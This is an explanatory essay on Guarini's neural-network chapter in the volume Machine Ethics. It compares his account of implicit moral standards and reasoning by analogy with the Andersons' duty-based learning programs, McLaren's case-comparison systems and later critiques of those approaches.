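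Dancy makes a similar objection to testing reasons by isolation, for example by asking whether a promise would count for or against an action if nothing else were relevant. This test also removes the enablers, including the fact that one is able to keep the promise. Guarini proposes removing the other contributing features but keeping the enablers. He concedes that this works only if no contributing feature also enables or disables another.

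### Reasoning from one case to another

Because the network cannot give reasons for its verdicts, Guarini distinguishes implicit reasons, which shape quick, unreflective classification, from explicit reasons, which people state and argue about. He uses the distinction to explain how someone might change a verdict without learning new facts about the case. His 2006 network could not change its verdicts in this way.

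A person might condemn abortion after rape but accept that one may disconnect oneself from the violinist. On hearing Thomson's comparison, they find the two cases similar and change their mind about abortion. Guarini suggests that something like the network's state space could explain this. The person classifies abortion as impermissible, but their implicit reasons already place it near the permissible cases. They experience this as an intuition of similarity, though they can't access everything behind it. On reflection, they recognise that they can't call the cases relevantly similar and still treat them differently unless they can point to a difference that matters.

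Doing this anyway is what Guarini calls a failure of procedural coherence, which is different from a contradiction. That failure doesn't settle the moral question, since another person could keep both verdicts by arguing that the difference between killing and letting die outweighs the similarities. But his account helps explain why the violinist case surprises people, since their explicit view of what matters can differ from the implicit reasons behind their classifications.

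The demand to treat similar cases alike is general, but it contains nothing about killing or burdens. People add moral content when they say what makes the cases similar, such as the use of force that Thomson points to. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini treats surveyable contributory standards as attempts to state such dimensions of similarity. Dancy can reply that a person may cite the use of force in these two cases without claiming that it counts the same way everywhere. Changing a verdict by analogy does seem to require being able to say what matters in the cases at hand. The network can't do this, but a person can do it without committing to a general standard.

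Reflection also has to work with a small number of cases. Guarini calculates that 100 cases allow a million comparisons of the form "this case is more similar to that one than to the other". Using a full truth table to check just 100 such statements for consistency would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, while the universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old. Even if unconscious processes can take account of far more cases, people have to be able to survey the reasons they exchange in an argument.

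This leaves a possibility that, according to Guarini, neither side of the debate had seriously considered. Features might have strong general tendencies to count in particular directions, and every system might need them to master moral classification, yet the conditions on those tendencies might be too many to list in ordinary language. Generalists would then be right that moral competence needs generality, and particularists that nobody could state it in a usable form. Guarini doesn't claim to have shown that human morality is like this, and he sees no reason to believe that it is true of his current network.

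## How does the chapter fit with the rest of the volume?

Many of the other contributors to *Machine Ethics* want to build machines that make ethical decisions, and several want those machines to follow principles that people can read. Their plans face a problem if moral competence depends on generalities that nobody can state in a usable form. In the same volume, Anderson and Anderson describe the field's aim as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving ethical dilemmas, so that they can act responsibly through their own decisions. One of their examples is a robot that reminds a woman to take her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox and then lectures her, while a relative watches over the internet. The robot's builder has to decide how it should weigh her health against her autonomy and privacy.

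The 31 chapters of *Machine Ethics* are divided into five parts, on the nature of machine ethics, its importance, the problems it raises, approaches to it, and its future. Guarini's chapter is the eighteenth, in Part IV, on approaches. The editors group him there with contributors who take an artificial intelligence approach, with separate groups for Asimov's laws of robotics, psychological and sociological approaches, and philosophical ones. The grouping fits his use of neural networks better than it fits his question, which comes from moral philosophy.

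A minority of the contributors share Guarini's reflexive motive. James Moor, the philosopher who wrote the opening chapter, lists understanding ethics better as one of three reasons to work on ethical machines. In their *Introduction* to Part V, Anderson and Anderson (2011) summarise a chapter by Helen Seville and Debora Field, who consider AI "ideally suited to exploring the processes of ethical reasoning". The editors also hope for progress in ethics, mainly because programming forces ethicists to be precise. Guarini, by contrast, doesn't need a precise moral theory before he trains a network. He trains it first, then looks for general standards in what it has learned.

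The difference in aims also affects the choice of cases. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher and one of the editors, advises against letting machines act on their own where people disagree about what is right. Guarini could build his 2013 simulations around abortion and the violinist because no patient depended on the output. A contested combination of views was useful to him because he wanted to know how someone could hold it.

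### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

*Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* lists no work by any other contributor to the volume in its references, so readers largely have to compare Guarini's network with the other proposals themselves. They could start with Moor's chapter, which, as Anderson and Anderson summarise it, distinguishes several ways values can apply to machines. Some machines simply have ethical effects. Robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races, for example, replaced young boys and freed them from slavery. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers followed ethical principles when they built it. A cash machine, for example, doesn't cheat its users, though it contains no principle about honesty.

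An explicit ethical agent works out for itself which action is best, much as a chess program works out a move. It represents the situation, identifies the possible actions and assesses them using an ethical theory. Human beings are full ethical agents, to whom we also attribute consciousness, intentions and free will.

Guarini's network is hard to place in this scheme, partly because it classifies acts but doesn't perform them. Unlike the designers of a cash machine, Guarini didn't limit the network's behaviour in advance, and its moral content comes from labelled cases. But it takes no account of what else Jack could have done, and it has no ethical theory to apply. The editors mention that some people would put neural networks that learn ethics in a grey area between implicit and explicit agents, and would conclude that a machine can be ethical without being an explicit agent. The editors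 don't name Guarini there, but the description suits his network well if its weights do contain implicit standards.

Susan Leigh Anderson accepts Moor's distinction but thinks he missed why it matters. In her chapter "Machine Metaethics", she argues that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify what it does. The machine must state, in language people understand, a principle they find intuitively acceptable, and it must have used that principle to calculate its behaviour.

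The last condition is the hardest for a neural network to meet. One could add a second program that gave a plausible principle for every verdict, but the principle would have played no part in reaching the verdict, like the confabulated reasons that Haidt thinks people give. Guarini's study of the hidden units comes closer to meeting the condition, because it examines how the network reached its verdicts. But an investigator has to do the study, and it yields only general tendencies, such as that killing counts against an act.

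This requirement doesn't settle the dispute between generalists and particularists, because it concerns what people need before they will trust a machine. Dancy could agree that a robot should have a stated principle while denying that a morally sensitive person needs one. He could also ask why a justification has to be a principle, since people often justify an act by pointing to what mattered in the situation. Part of the Andersons' answer is that principles help a machine in situations its designers didn't anticipate. But Guarini's network also handles new cases, within its small vocabulary, without having been given a principle.

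In arguing for explicit principles, the Andersons cite Guarini's 2006 view that people seem to need principles when they revise their moral beliefs, for instance to pick out the relevant difference between two similar cases. He had also argued that an artificial agent that couldn't question its original training cases would need a designer who never made mistakes. The Andersons agree with him that cases alone aren't enough, but they go further and also want a principle that settles what to do when moral considerations conflict.

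### Learning a principle from cases

In the last chapter of Part IV, *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) look for such principles by having a program learn from ethicists. They build on Ross's theory of duties. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty should prevail in a conflict, and that doesn't help a machine.

Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, explain their earlier method with a medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused treatment, and the doctor can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option receives a score from −2 (a strong violation) to +2 (strong satisfaction) on three duties: to respect autonomy, to avoid harm and to promote the patient's welfare. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, understanding that the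 drug would probably prevent some mild complications.

| Option | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

According to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept the refusal. Adding up the scores gives the wrong answer, since accepting totals 0 and trying again totals +1. A principle for these cases therefore has to combine the duties in some other way.

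With this scoring, the dilemma has 18 possible versions. The Andersons gave a learning program the correct answers to four of them, and it found a principle that also gives the correct answers to the other 14. On this principle, the doctor should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The religious patient's decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it. If the patient had refused out of an irrational fear, the decision would not be fully autonomous, and the doctor should challenge it because accepting it would allow preventable harm.

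The program used inductive logic programming, a technique for searching for logical rules that fit labelled examples. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes how a later program, GenEth, does this. It starts with a rule under which all actions are equally good, then adds conditions until the rule excludes every wrong choice in the examples and still includes every right one.

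In one illustration, a car should take control from a driver who is speeding for no apparent reason, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. So one clause of the learned principle favours keeping to the speed limit, unless this is much worse for preventing harm to people. Each clause comes from particular cases, so the system can justify an action by showing the clause and the cases it came from. Guarini's network can't do anything similar, because every training case affects the same weights.

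In Guarini's vocabulary, the duties are contributory standards, while the medical principle works as a total standard for one narrow kind of dilemma, since the verdict follows from the duty scores. The principle is also easily surveyable. But the Andersons' success is poor evidence that moral competence requires principles, because they build duties into their method from the start. In the 2015 version, each clause sets only minimum levels for the duties, so satisfying a duty more fully can never count against an action, as Dancy's holism allows. Guarini's input patterns contain no information about which way a feature counts, so a regular tendency in his network is more informative, though his choice of labels may explain it.

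The Andersons believe that the medical principle was implicit in the ethicists' judgements, although nobody had stated it before. Guarini makes a similar claim about the standards implicit in a network. A particularist could reply that a principle can match 18 scored cases without having guided the ethicists. Much of the moral skill may also lie in the scoring, since someone has to judge how autonomous a decision is and how serious the harm would be before applying the principle.

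GenEth also partly addresses the problem that contrast cases pose. If two cases have the same scores but ethicists give different verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, either the cases differ in some feature that nobody has mentioned, or the scale needs finer degrees. The ethicists then add the missing feature or degrees. Guarini's network cannot signal that its description of a case is incomplete, but even in GenEth a person has to recognise the new feature.

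### Comparing cases and applying rules

In the chapter just before Guarini's, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), Bruce McLaren observes that ethical reasoning relies on abstract principles, which are hard to apply by formal deduction. The editors count him among those who are uneasy about letting machines make ethical decisions, and his programs only help people make such decisions.

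*Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes two of these programs. Truth-Teller, which McLaren developed with Kevin Ashley, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. The description of each dilemma covers the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for them. The program matches the reasons in the two cases and prints a comparison in ordinary language. It lists reasons for and against telling the truth that apply to both cases, more strongly to one, or to only one.

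SIROCCO, the second program, takes a single case in engineering ethics, written in a simplified language that records the order of events. It returns relevant parts of the professional code, similar past cases and further suggestions. A review board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers had published hundreds of analysed cases that such a program could draw on. SIROCCO retrieved codes and cases more accurately than most other methods of the time, though less well than a human.

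Guarini's network can't produce a written comparison or identify a relevant rule. A person can measure the distances between cases in its state space, but then has to work out what nearby cases have in common. McLaren's Truth-Teller lists the similarities and differences, which someone needs when deciding whether to treat two cases alike. However, neither of McLaren's programs produces a verdict, which is the network's only output.

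In 2006, Guarini considered a way to narrow this gap. According to Zhong and colleagues, he discussed a second network, the Metanet, which takes the classifier's outputs and is meant to identify pairs of similar cases with different verdicts and flag the features that make the difference. This would help find cases to re-examine, but it wouldn't settle whether the difference justifies the two verdicts or which of them should change.

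Other chapters in Part IV rely more heavily on rules. Thomas Powers considers a Kantian machine that would test whether everyone could act on a proposed rule of conduct. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues aim for robots whose decisions are, in the words of their title, "guaranteed to be ethically correct". There is no such guarantee for a network that generalises from examples. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues combine rules with analogies to earlier cases, similar to how Guarini thinks people use standards and comparisons when they reflect.

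### How others have used the chapter

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists eight works that cite *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics*, three of them by Guarini himself. The list omits *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), in which Hooker and Kim credit the Andersons with showing that machine ethics should rest on principles, and add "cf. Guarini 2011". The "cf." refers readers to Guarini for comparison without indicating whether he agrees. His middle ground supports Hooker and Kim only in part, because standards implicit in a network are not the explicit rules they want for machines.

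Hooker and Kim then criticise the Andersons for relying on the intuitions of ethicists. They argue that morally irrelevant details can influence people's intuitions, and that the evidence suggests professionals do little better than anyone else. The same worry applies to the labels in Guarini's training cases, but it matters less there because he wants to model how people classify cases and doesn't need the labels to be right.

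Hooker and Kim also object to the scoring of autonomy. Suppose a company testifies falsely against a manager accused of fraud, and 10,000 stockholders benefit slightly when she goes to prison. They argue that the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, but only −2 if there were a single stockholder. The objection works against a system that adds up scores, but the Andersons' medical principle doesn't add them up. It protects a fully autonomous refusal no matter how much the patient would gain from treatment.

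Hooker and Kim ask whether a person's reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way, a method that needs no labelled cases. For example, someone might steal a watch from an open display partly because it is easy to get away with. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would lock the watches away and that reason would no longer hold, so the plan fails the test. Guarini also thinks people must treat similar cases alike, but he expects them to learn from experience with cases what makes cases similar.

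Researchers who build artificial moral agents mostly cite Guarini's other papers. Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, single him out as a forerunner of their model, which uses neural networks and a process modelled on evolution to develop virtues in a machine. According to *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), Howard and Muntean's project is promising in theory but lacks crucial details, and it is unclear how such agents would handle tasks beyond the kind of classification Guarini studied in 2006.

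Zhong and colleagues also discuss the 2006 paper rather than the chapter. They divide the field into top-down systems that apply an established theory or set of rules, bottom-up systems that learn from examples, and hybrids of the two. Guarini's network and McLaren's programs count as bottom-up, and the Andersons' medical program counts as a hybrid because it learns how to balance duties that people specified in advance. Delphi (2021), a much larger model that answers moral questions in ordinary language, is also bottom-up. Its critics found that rewording a question could change the answer, a weakness similar to the order effects in Guarini's networks.

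The survey describes Guarini's 2006 work as following the particularist viewpoint. That description fits the training but not his conclusion that particularism may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principles.
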